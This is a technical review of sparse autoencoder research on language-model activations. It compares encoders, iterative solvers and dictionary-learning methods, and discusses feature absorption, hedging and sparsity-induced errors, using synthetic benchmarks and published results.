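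Smith used *gradient pursuit*, a version of matching pursuit that runs efficiently on graphics processors. At each step, it adds the atom with the largest inner product with the remainder $r$ to the chosen set. It then adjusts all the chosen coefficients together. The direction of the adjustment is $g$, which contains the inner products of $r$ with the chosen atoms and zeros elsewhere. The step size that reduces the error most is

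$$\frac{(Dg)^\top r}{\|Dg\|_2^2}.$$

Finally, it sets any negative coefficients to zero. For the three-atom activation $0.4\,d_1 + d_2$, two steps give strengths of 0.3 and 0.8. They find the correct support, which the one-pass ReLU encoder does not, but correcting the strengths takes more steps or a least-squares fit.

The measure of success was *loss recovered*, which is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructed activations as from the originals, and 0% if it does no better than with the activations set to zero. At a given L0, ITO recovered clearly more loss than the SAE's own encoder. A random dictionary of the same size did very poorly even with ITO, so most of the performance depended on the learned atoms.

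The best dictionary came from an SAE trained with an L0 of 99, and it outperformed dictionaries trained at lower L0 even when ITO could use only about 20 atoms per activation. Keeping only the largest outputs of the original encoder led to a similar conclusion. Training at a higher L0 and reducing it afterwards may therefore improve an SAE without any iterative solver.

ITO's activations were highly correlated with the encoder's when a feature was strongly active but barely correlated when it was weakly active, and the two methods often chose different latents. Smith looked at a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability. Part of ITO's gain in loss recovered probably comes from correcting the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty rather than from finding better supports. SAE encoders also produce many small activations that raise L0 but contribute little. Smith did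 not recommend ITO as a general replacement for the encoder without a more detailed study of how interpretable its codes are. The true features of GPT-2-style models are unknown, so testing whether the new codes are more accurate also requires synthetic data.

### Doing without a trained encoder

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) drop gradient-based training in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. Their dictionary consists of activations from the language model. The algorithm starts with a small set, such as the most common activations, and reconstructs each new activation by matching pursuit. If the squared error exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it scales the new activation to length 1 and adds it to the dictionary. A lower $\tau$ gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors.

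This makes training about 100 times faster. A dictionary for GPT-2 Small took eight minutes to train on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. The dictionaries reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens, whereas the SAEs in the comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, while the largest models with openly available SAEs at the time had 27 billion.

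On two Pythia models, ITDA's reconstructions usually preserved the language model's predictions better than those of ReLU SAEs but worse than those of TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were substantially worse than those of the available SAEs. ITDA therefore did worse than one-pass encoders in several cases, even though its inference was iterative.

The way the dictionary is built is a likely reason. If activations are sums of many features, each stored atom is also such a sum, and matching pursuit cannot split it. In one of the Llama examples, matching pursuit decomposes the activation for the word "on", which follows "information" in a patent about cameras. The largest weight goes to an atom from another text about electronic imaging, and the fifth largest to an atom from a sentence about gathering information on childbirth. Both atoms are recognisably related to the input,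 but each also encodes the rest of its own context.

An atom's origin can also mislead. One Llama atom comes from the token "a" but responds most strongly to offers of homework help. Leask and colleagues recommend ITDA mainly for models where SAE training is too expensive, not as a general replacement for SAEs.

### Does amortisation cause the usual SAE defects?

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) attributes several common defects of SAEs to amortised inference. These include dead latents, *dense latents* (which are active on a large share of inputs) and *feature splitting* (in which several latents share one concept). Another is *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers, as the "animal" latent did on dogs.

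They measure the amortisation gap by the objective. As an unofficial summary on Papernotes gives it, the gap for an activation $y$ is

$$\Delta(y) = \big(\|y - Dx_a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x_a\|_1\big) - \big(\|y - Dx_o\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x_o\|_1\big),$$

where $x_a$ is the encoder's code and $x_o$ is the code that minimises the objective for the same activation and dictionary. Because this objective is convex, an iterative solver can compute $x_o$ as accurately as needed, and NP-hardness plays no part.

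Closing this gap does not always bring the code closer to the truth. For the earlier three-atom activation $0.4\,d_1 + d_2$ with $\lambda = 0.4$, the one-pass encoder uses only atom 2, at strength 0.8, with an objective value of 0.44. The optimal code also uses only atom 2, but at strength 0.6, with an objective value of 0.40. Closing the gap of 0.04 therefore moves atom 2's strength further from its true value of 1.

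To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and change only the inference. *Full amortisation* uses the encoder's output. *Semi-amortised* inference starts from that output and improves it with a few ISTA steps for each activation. *Non-amortised* inference solves for every code from scratch. They adjust $\lambda$ to keep the share of active latents similar. They report that the defects became much less severe as they relied less on amortisation. Papernotes gives these figures for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, along with results for LocA-SAE, a method that Sun and colleagues propose:

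| Model and SAE | Inference | Normalised squared error | Dead latents | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | full amortisation | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | semi-amortised | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | local amortisation | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | full amortisation | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
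| Gemma, JumpReLU | semi-amortised | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The splitting column shows how much the F1 score for detecting a labelled concept improves when the detector uses two latents instead of one.

The first row is a weak baseline because its normalised error of 1.499 is worse than the error of about 1 from always outputting the average activation. A well-trained TopK SAE should do far better, so refinement probably helps a good encoder less than the drop to 0.087 suggests.

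ISTA can revive a dead latent because its steps use the decoder's atoms, not the encoder's rows. Even if the encoder never activates a latent, the latent's atom can still match part of the input not yet reconstructed. But an atom that was never active in training is unlikely to have acquired a meaningful direction, so a lower share of dead latents does not by itself mean better features.

The most surprising result is that absorption on Gemma fell from 0.923 to zero. If the dictionary has merged "animal" into its "dog" atom, the "animal" latent won't activate on dogs, whichever solver is used. Better inference can remove absorption only where the encoder fails to activate a general atom that the best code would use. Either most of the absorption in this SAE was of that kind, or the metric is also affected by something else that refinement changes.

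Other results in the same summary suggest that amortisation is not the only cause. With a BatchTopK SAE, increasing the number of ISTA steps from 5 to 50 reduced the error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption changed only from 0.110 to 0.121. During training, the average amortisation gap also shrank while the defects grew worse. Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that improving the global objective need not improve the features. The results are equally consistent with the defects being part of the objective's optimum, in which case a stronger solver would preserve them.

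LocA-SAE, short for Local Amortized SAE, aims for some of these gains without a solver. It starts from a trained SAE and calculates an *angular variance* for each latent $j$,

$$1 - \|\mu_j\|_2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of the activations on which the latent is active, each first scaled to length 1. If these activations all point the same way, the value is 0. If they point in many directions, it is close to 1, which Sun and colleagues treat as a sign that the latent mixes several meanings. They sort the latents into eight groups by this value. Each group gets its own encoder and its own TopK limit, for example 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, while the decoder remains shared. Fine-tuning then adjusts the new encoders.

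If each encoder computes only the latents in its own group, stacking the eight matrices gives one ordinary encoder matrix, so the rank argument against one-pass encoders still applies. The differences are that latents compete only within their group and that there is extra fine-tuning. On Pythia, LocA-SAE had lower splitting and absorption scores than semi-amortised inference but almost five times the reconstruction error. A fairer test of the grouping would give an ordinary TopK SAE the same fine-tuning and total L0.

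### Cost per token

The table below shows the computation needed for one GPT-2 activation, including the final reconstruction. The dimensions are those O'Neill and colleagues used, $m = 768$ and $n = 16{,}896$. The first, third and last rows use their formulas, and the other rows come from counting matrix products in the same way.

| Method | Million FLOPs per token | Relative to the SAE |
|---|---|---|
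| One-pass SAE | 52 | 1 |
| LocA-SAE, with each latent computed once | 52 | 1 |
| Multilayer encoder, $H = 8{,}448$ | 324 | 6 |
| SAE plus 5 ISTA steps | 312 | 6 |
| SAE plus 25 ISTA steps | 1,350 | 26 |
| Matching pursuit, 36 atoms | 930 | 18 |
| Gradient pursuit, 36 steps, dense arithmetic | 2,800 | 54 |
| ITO by gradient descent, 100 steps | 5,200 | 100 |

At inference, ITDA would take as much compute as matching pursuit with a dictionary of the same size, so it saves compute only in training. According to Papernotes, semi-amortised inference achieves most of its reduction in defects with 5 to 25 ISTA steps.

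GPT-2 Small needs only about 250 million FLOPs per token, so running the multilayer encoder on one layer's activations takes more compute than running the whole language model. On a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, the SAE would encode all 406 million training tokens once in about three and a half minutes, while 100 steps of ITO would take about six hours. A researcher who only wants to examine 10,000 activations with a finished dictionary could run the same 100 steps in about half a second.

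## Encoder or dictionary as the source of error

A solver can use only the atoms in its dictionary. If an SAE's atoms point in the wrong directions, even the best code misdescribes the activation, and a stronger solver helps little. In a language model, nobody knows the true features, so researchers can't tell from a wrong code whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the error. With synthetic data, the true features are known, and researchers can separate the two sources of error by keeping an SAE's dictionary and replacing only the encoder, or by giving the solver the true dictionary.

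### Holding combinations out of training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations $y = Dx$ from random atoms, in most runs with $k = 10$ active features whose strengths were uniform between 0 and 1. In training, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list, though second-half features appeared in other training examples. In the test, feature 1 occurred only with features from the second half. An encoder that relies on which features usually accompany feature 1 will fail this test, while a solver that uses only the activation and the dictionary does not rely on those co-occurrences.

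They compared four ways of finding the codes:

- FISTA with the true dictionary.
- *DL-FISTA*, a classical dictionary-learning method that alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary.
- SAEs with several kinds of encoder.
- FISTA with the finished dictionary of one of those SAEs.

One score was the MCC between true and recovered codes. Another was the accuracy of a logistic classifier that used the codes to predict whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5.

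With the true dictionary, FISTA had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations for every $n$ from 50 to 10,000. On new combinations its MCC was at least 0.83, and the classifier's accuracy was about 0.97. The activations therefore contain enough information, and a standard solver can extract it.

DL-FISTA came close to this when there were few features. Up to $n = 500$, its codes reached 0.92 accuracy on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. The paper's conclusion extends this advantage to $n = 1{,}000$. By $n = 10{,}000$, DL-FISTA's MCC had fallen to about 0.3. Performance fell about equally on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the atoms were wrong.

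Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the field needs dictionary-learning algorithms that scale. However, these runs used 5,000 training samples for every $n$. A typical feature was active in 500 samples at $n = 100$ but in only five at $n = 10{,}000$, where there were also fewer samples than atoms, so storing the samples as atoms would fit them perfectly. The fall in MCC may therefore reflect a lack of data more than the computational hardness of dictionary learning.

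A separate test supports this reading. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raised DL-FISTA's MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. But even with 100,000 samples, the ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Replacing the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs the MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own code instead of from zero made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem.

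The sparsity penalty in this comparison was a thousand times the one used to train the SAEs, so the paper also tests a range of penalties. The upper row of the table shows the result at the best penalty. The lower row combines figures from separate experiments, and the 0.87 in that row is the result for new combinations.

| SAE | Features | MCC with the SAE's encoder | MCC with FISTA and the SAE's dictionary | MCC with FISTA and the true dictionary |
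|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.87 | at least 0.95 |

At 5,000 features, better inference closes about a fifth of the gap to the true dictionary. For the TopK SAE with 100 features, it closes most of the gap, because this SAE had learned good atoms, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and most of its error came from the encoder. Five rounds of dictionary updates starting from its atoms raised the MCC to 0.94, whereas a random start took about 50 rounds to reach that level.

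The paper gives conflicting accounts of the cause. Its conclusion names dictionary learning as the bottleneck and says that replacing the encoder does not help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' ICML abstract likewise calls the failure "not an amortisation problem". But one appendix reports that running FISTA on the SAEs' dictionaries consistently improved on the SAEs, especially for new combinations. Another appendix names the encoder as the bottleneck, because the SAEs' MCC levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 however many dimensions the activations had. That appendix compares the SAEs with methods that differ in both dictionary and solver, so the comparison cannot show which of the two is at fault.

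The counts of wrongly active latents have a similar problem. With 5,000 features, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per activation, of which about one was correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number, ten, but only 3% of them were correct. The paper attributes these errors to the encoder, but they are weak evidence for that because the latents were poorly matched to features. The paper matches them by comparing atoms, and at this size the average cosine similarity between matched atoms was only 0.2 to 0.35.

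The data do support the narrower conclusion that a better solver can recover only a little once training has produced bad atoms. The encoder may still have caused those bad atoms, because during training each atom moves to reduce the error on the activations where its latent is active. If the encoder activates the latent on the wrong inputs, the atom moves in the wrong direction. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the two parts of an SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. DL-FISTA, which used a per-sample solver throughout training, found good atoms where most SAEs did not. It also used a different rule for updating the dictionary, so either difference could explain its success.

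Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed in a small experiment that amortisation itself can cause errors. They gave an SAE's encoder a hidden layer of 256 units and trained the SAE on three features in two dimensions, leaving out one pair of features. The SAE recovered the pairs in its training data almost perfectly, but it assigned every activation from the omitted pair to a combination from training. The larger encoder had reduced the amortisation gap only on data like its training data.

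### Linear probes on language models

The comparison with linear probes matters because researchers want to use SAEs for tasks such as detecting a concept in a text. In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a large collection of classification tasks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that in these tests SAE codes gave no advantage over linear probes on the raw activations, including when the test data differed from the training data.

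An SAE computes its code from the activation alone, so the code cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation does. It can only make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that accurate sparse codes should do this under superposition, and that SAEs fail to do so because their codes are inaccurate. They tested this on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms and a logistic classifier on each method's codes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

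| Dataset | DL-FISTA | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 96.96 | 95.71 | 96.86 |
| Biographies, set 2 | 95.53 | 93.55 | 95.28 |
| Biographies, set 3 | 93.47 | 92.21 | 93.11 |
| Amazon reviews | 91.89 | 89.65 | 91.55 |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 96.97 | 95.45 | 96.80 |
| GitHub code | 96.71 | 96.33 | 96.83 |
| AG News | 94.93 | 94.62 | 94.55 |
| Europarl | 99.87 | 99.50 | 99.94 |
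| **Mean** | **95.79** | **94.63** | **95.62** |

A corrigendum to the paper replaced the standard deviations in this table with standard errors, added the missing standard errors for the linear probe, and corrected the highlighting. It states that the conclusions are unchanged. The standard errors of the three means are 0.04 to 0.06 points.

DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six, but the margins are small. If each test set had 1,000 texts, as in the paper's test on the smaller model Pythia-70M, the average lead over the linear probe is about 14 texts out of 8,000. The standard errors cover only the variation between training runs, and choosing different test texts could change the scores more than retraining does. On Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA scored 92.38%, and the SAE and the linear probe both scored 92.21%. The dictionaries in that test were trained on only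 50,000 tokens, which is very little for an SAE.

These datasets also do not hold out combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for language that does, so their main claim about SAEs remains untested on real text. A good score on one label also does not imply that a method has recovered the features. In the synthetic data with 10,000 features, a linear probe separated strong from weak values of feature 1 with an AUC of about 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its MCC over all the features was only 0.07.

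### A benchmark with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built synthetic data that look more like a language model's activations. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The most common feature has a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. Random correlations also link features across the hierarchies.

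The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because an SAE on a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. Each was trained on 200 million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its atom and computed its F1 score.

The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88. Logistic probes trained on labelled activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

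A logistic probe applies one linear threshold to the activation, and so does a JumpReLU latent. A one-pass encoder with the right weights could therefore detect these features almost perfectly. Most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 must come from how SAEs are trained, without labels and with too few latents, rather than from the form of the encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not draw out this implication of the comparison.

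One-pass detection works here because interference is weak compared with the features. Active features typically have a strength of 4 to 5, and 34 of them in 768 dimensions add interference of about 0.95 to the reading of another feature. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' 100-feature data, the interference is about 0.27, but the average strength is 0.5 and many active features are much weaker than that. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary more, the F1 of every SAE fell.

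The narrow dictionary causes a separate error. In a comment on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a follow-up post, Chanin reports fitting a decoder with 4,096 atoms directly to the true codes. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the true ones, compared with 0.78 for the best SAE in the original benchmark. (*SynthSAEBench* calls this average MCC, but the MCC of Barin-Pacela and colleagues compares codes.) Even perfect inference leads to imperfect atoms, because an atom can lower the training loss by partly covering features that have no atom of their own. If "poodle" has no atom, for example, the "dog" atom can reduce the error by pointing partly towards the "poodle" direction.

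### Matching pursuit SAEs

If one-pass encoders were the main problem, an SAE with a stronger encoder should recover the features better. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces such an SAE, the *MP-SAE*, which uses matching pursuit as its encoder. Gradient descent trains the dictionary through every step of the algorithm.

Costa and colleagues designed the MP-SAE for hierarchies in which parent and child directions are perpendicular but siblings may be similar. Once the encoder has subtracted a parent such as "animal", the remainder has no component along that atom, so the encoder can pick a more specific feature next. On small synthetic trees, they found that the MP-SAE preserved this structure better than other SAEs.

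On *SynthSAEBench*, MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best of all the designs, but their F1 scores were poor and their atoms matched the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, and hence more superposition, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, while the other SAEs explained less of the variance.

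A simple calculation suggests why. The best match among 4,096 random atoms can, on its own, account for about 0.9% of any vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 dimensions and 5.2% in 256 dimensions. The atoms are unrelated to how the vector arose, so they match it only by chance, and chance matches are better when there are fewer dimensions.

Matching pursuit exploits such matches at every step. After it has picked the clearly present features, the remainder consists of weak features, features without an atom and errors from earlier picks. The algorithm uses its remaining picks on whichever atoms happen to fit. Because each pick lowers the error, training adjusts the atoms to make further picks of this kind more useful. A one-pass encoder never computes the remainder, so it has less opportunity to do this, and this limitation keeps its latents closer to what a single threshold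 can detect.

The same pattern appears on a language model. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The MP-SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, but they did worse when a classifier could use only one or 16 latents. They also had more feature absorption, which Costa and colleagues had hoped to avoid. With the fastest-converging settings of the original algorithm, training took about a day, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. Chanin does not present this as a rigorous analysis, and it covers only a few SAEs.

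A small amount of extra inference may work better than a lot. In the follow-up post, Chanin had the AI model Claude look for ways to improve the benchmark score. A package of changes raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97. One change was a LISTA-style encoder that corrects its first estimate once, at 30% strength. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well.

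Bussmann reports an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, also found by Claude agents, which runs after training. For each active latent $i$ with value $\hat{x}_i$, it computes

$$d_i^\top (y - \hat{y}) + \hat{x}_i \|d_i\|_2^2 ,$$

which is the inner product of atom $i$ with what would be left unexplained if that atom alone were removed. If the other active atoms already account for the evidence, the score is low and the method switches the latent off. This uses the remainder to remove latents, whereas matching pursuit uses it to add them.

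Both searches tested many ideas against one benchmark, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. Chanin's results on language models were mixed, and applying the correction at 30% strength seemed to break the SAE.

### Why refinement can help and a stronger encoder can hurt

These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that a few ISTA steps after training reduce dead latents and absorption. The results differ partly because the solver runs at different stages. In the refinement experiments, it ran on a fixed dictionary that had been trained with a one-pass encoder. In an MP-SAE, the solver runs throughout training, so the atoms adapt to whatever helps it lower the error.

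The experiments also used different measures. The refinement experiments were on language models, where the true features are unknown, and one of their clearest gains was in reconstruction. MP-SAEs also improve reconstruction, but the experiments on synthetic data show that this can happen while the features get worse. Vafaii and colleagues also report that refinement left the probing scores of BatchTopK SAEs almost unchanged, and that solving from scratch made feature splitting worse in one Gemma SAE. Refinement can therefore correct an encoder's mistakes on a given dictionary without making the atoms more accurate.

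Vafaii and colleagues try to improve both parts at once. Their model, *BeFOND*, has no encoder. For each activation, it repeatedly updates its estimates of the probability that each latent is on. Latents with overlapping atoms suppress one another, as in LISTA. The model also penalizes moving a latent's probability away from its usual value, which may discourage the chance matches that MP-SAEs exploit.

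BeFOND's rule for learning the dictionary addresses the slow learning of rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, an atom receives a useful update only when its latent is active. If one feature is active on 40% of inputs and another on 0.05%, as at the extremes of *SynthSAEBench*, error in the slowest direction of learning takes at least 800 times as long to shrink by the same proportion as error in the fastest. BeFOND rescales the updates by how often latents are active and how often they are active together. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this makes every atom learn at the same rate.

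On *SynthSAEBench*, BeFOND matched the true atoms better than every SAE tested, and its lead grew with superposition. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, a classifier using a single BeFOND latent was 78.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. The difference was much smaller with five latents. BeFOND had a clearer lead, 0.827 to 0.748, on a test of whether editing latents changes one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others.

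Their comparison also included another iterative model, which learned its dictionary with Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs. It scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the one-pass SAEs on both tests, so iterative inference during training was not enough to outperform them. The two iterative models infer their codes differently, so the learning rule may not explain the whole gap between their scores. Inference clearly mattered within BeFOND. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions between latents, the learned atoms matched the true ones less well, and this decline was larger when the features overlapped more.

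## Whether learned dictionaries match true features

The SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* had fewer latents than the data had features, so they could not have matched every feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each SAE as many latents as there were features, set its L0 to the true value and made the features occur independently. Most of the SAEs still learned the wrong atoms.

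### Planted features

The data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at once, with strengths around 1. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The other three designs, including BatchTopK, still explained about 67% of the variance, which would seem like a reasonable reconstruction in a language model.

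The formula $k\ln(n/k)$ gives $20 \ln 160$, or about 101 dimensions, so the 100 available fall just short even if the constant is 1. With the constant of 2 from the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, about 203 are needed. Even a standard solver with the true dictionary would probably get many codes wrong. A one-pass encoder would do worse. If its rows equal the true atoms, interference adds an error of about 0.5 to each reading, which lifts more than 50 inactive features above 1 by chance. By this rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 largest readings belong to active features.

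The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether SAEs can compute the right codes, but the TopK result shows that training can find the atoms even when individual codes are unreliable. Training fits each atom to many activations, so interference from unrelated features probably averages out.

The TopK result also narrows down why the other designs failed. It shows that the data contain enough information to determine the dictionary, that gradient descent can find it, and that a one-pass encoder is good enough for learning the atoms. The remaining explanations are the training objective, including the rule that chooses the active latents, and an optimiser that gets stuck under some rules. BatchTopK minimises the same squared error as TopK and differs only in choosing latents across a whole batch. In theory its rule should suit these data better, because the number of active features varies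 by four or five around 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions. As with Plascencia's SAEs, starting a run from the true dictionary would help to show whether the objective or the optimiser caused the failures.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features were active on about three activations in a million and the most common on 6%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Under this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for more than 98%. The features that TopK missed hardly ever occur, so a lack of data may explain much of its shortfall, but it can't explain why the other three designs did so much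 worse on the same data.

The ranking of the designs may not hold in other training settings. When Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK again matched the true atoms best and Matryoshka worst, although Matryoshka had ranked first in that benchmark's own tests.

### Absorption lowers the loss

Merging the "dog" and "animal" features in the earlier example lowered the L1 penalty. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect in detail, with "starts with S" as the general feature and the word "short" as the specific one.

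Suppose again that the two features have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each with strength 1. Out of 100 activations, 20 contain only "starts with S", 5 contain both features, and 75 contain neither. The merged dictionary, with $d_1$ and a unit atom along $d_1 + d_2$, still reconstructs all 100 exactly.

| Activation | Number in 100 | L0 with the true dictionary | L0 with the merged dictionary |
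|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1$ | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total over 100 activations** | | **30** | **25** |

No dictionary can have a total below 25, because every non-zero activation needs at least one latent. The merged dictionary is therefore a global optimum of L0 under exact reconstruction, and the true one is not. The same holds for the L1 penalty. By the triangle inequality, the weights in an exact code with unit atoms must sum to at least the length of the activation. The merged dictionary reaches this minimum, with a total of $20 + 5\sqrt2 \approx 27.1$, versus 30 for the true dictionary.

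Gradient descent can also get from the true dictionary to the merged one without crossing a barrier. Chanin and colleagues use a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 to describe the steps in between. The encoder rows are $d_1 - \delta d_2$ and $d_2$, and the decoder columns are $d_1$ and $d_2 + \delta d_1$. For the activation $d_1 + d_2$, the latents output $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

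$$(1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2 .$$

Reconstruction stays perfect as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, while the L1 penalty on this activation falls steadily from 2 to 1. (If the decoder columns have length 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41.) At $\delta = 1$, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". L0 drops only at that point, so the L1 penalty gives gradient descent a slope to follow where L0 would not.

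The effect does not require the features to have equal strengths or form a strict hierarchy. In a toy model where the general feature's strength varied, its latent's output was only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and zero when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's latent still fell to 0.67 on activations containing both.

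Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but does not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The atom of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe finds. This is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. Removing only the probe's direction from the atom eliminated this effect, so the model was using the absorbed component.

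Every SAE in their study showed some absorption, and the wider and sparser ones showed more. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 0.35 and note that it depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand. The measure counts an absorption only if one latent clearly dominates and the main latents do not activate at all, so it probably misses milder cases. It also uses the probe's direction as ground truth.

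Absorption therefore results from the objective rather than the solver. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still occur in them because a merged atom frees one of the $k$ active slots for another feature.

### Too few latents

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than features. It defines *hedging* as an atom mixing in a correlated feature that has no atom of its own, as in the earlier example of "dog" and "poodle".

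Their simplest example has a single latent. Suppose "starts with S" occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with "short" on another 10%. Let the latent's atom have length 1 and make an angle $\theta$ with $d_1$, turning towards $d_2$, and let the encoder use the same direction. The average squared error is

$$0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 .$$

At the true direction, $\theta = 0$, this equals 0.100. The minimum is 0.070, at an angle of about 17°, where the atom contains 0.3 units of "short" for every unit of "starts with S". An L1 penalty hardly moves the minimum, because the latent is active on the same inputs at both angles. If the two features occur together less often than chance, the best atom contains a negative amount of the second feature. Even when they are independent and the latent is correct, the constant vector in the decoder includes part of the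 missing feature.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error, but increases absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that had no new latents. If the old atoms had been hedging, the new latents should take over some of their content, and the old atoms should change along the new atoms' directions. The old atoms did change along those directions by more than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and most strongly at 4,096 and below. This fits hedging but does not prove that the original atoms were wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that the language model may merge correlated features, in which case a mixed atom would describe the model correctly.

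The objective is again the cause, and the choice of dictionary size makes the problem worse. A larger dictionary would remove hedging in these toy examples, but nobody knows how many latents a dictionary for a language model would need.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still learn the wrong features if its L0 is too small. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this without any superposition, using 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5 its atoms were mixtures of correlated features. The mixtures had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. When fewer latents than features are active, an atom reduces the error by including part of the features that usually occur with its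 own.

This happens even when training starts from the true dictionary, so unlucky starting weights are not the cause. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, they started there and set the L0 to 1.8, and the atoms moved away from the true dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

An L0 that was too high also produced mixed atoms, but many latents remained correct. SAEs whose L0 was lowered during training from 20 to the correct value of 11 learned the right features, whereas those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. The wrong atoms learned early seem to lie near a local minimum that later training does not leave, so in this case a poor objective early in training leads to an optimisation problem later.

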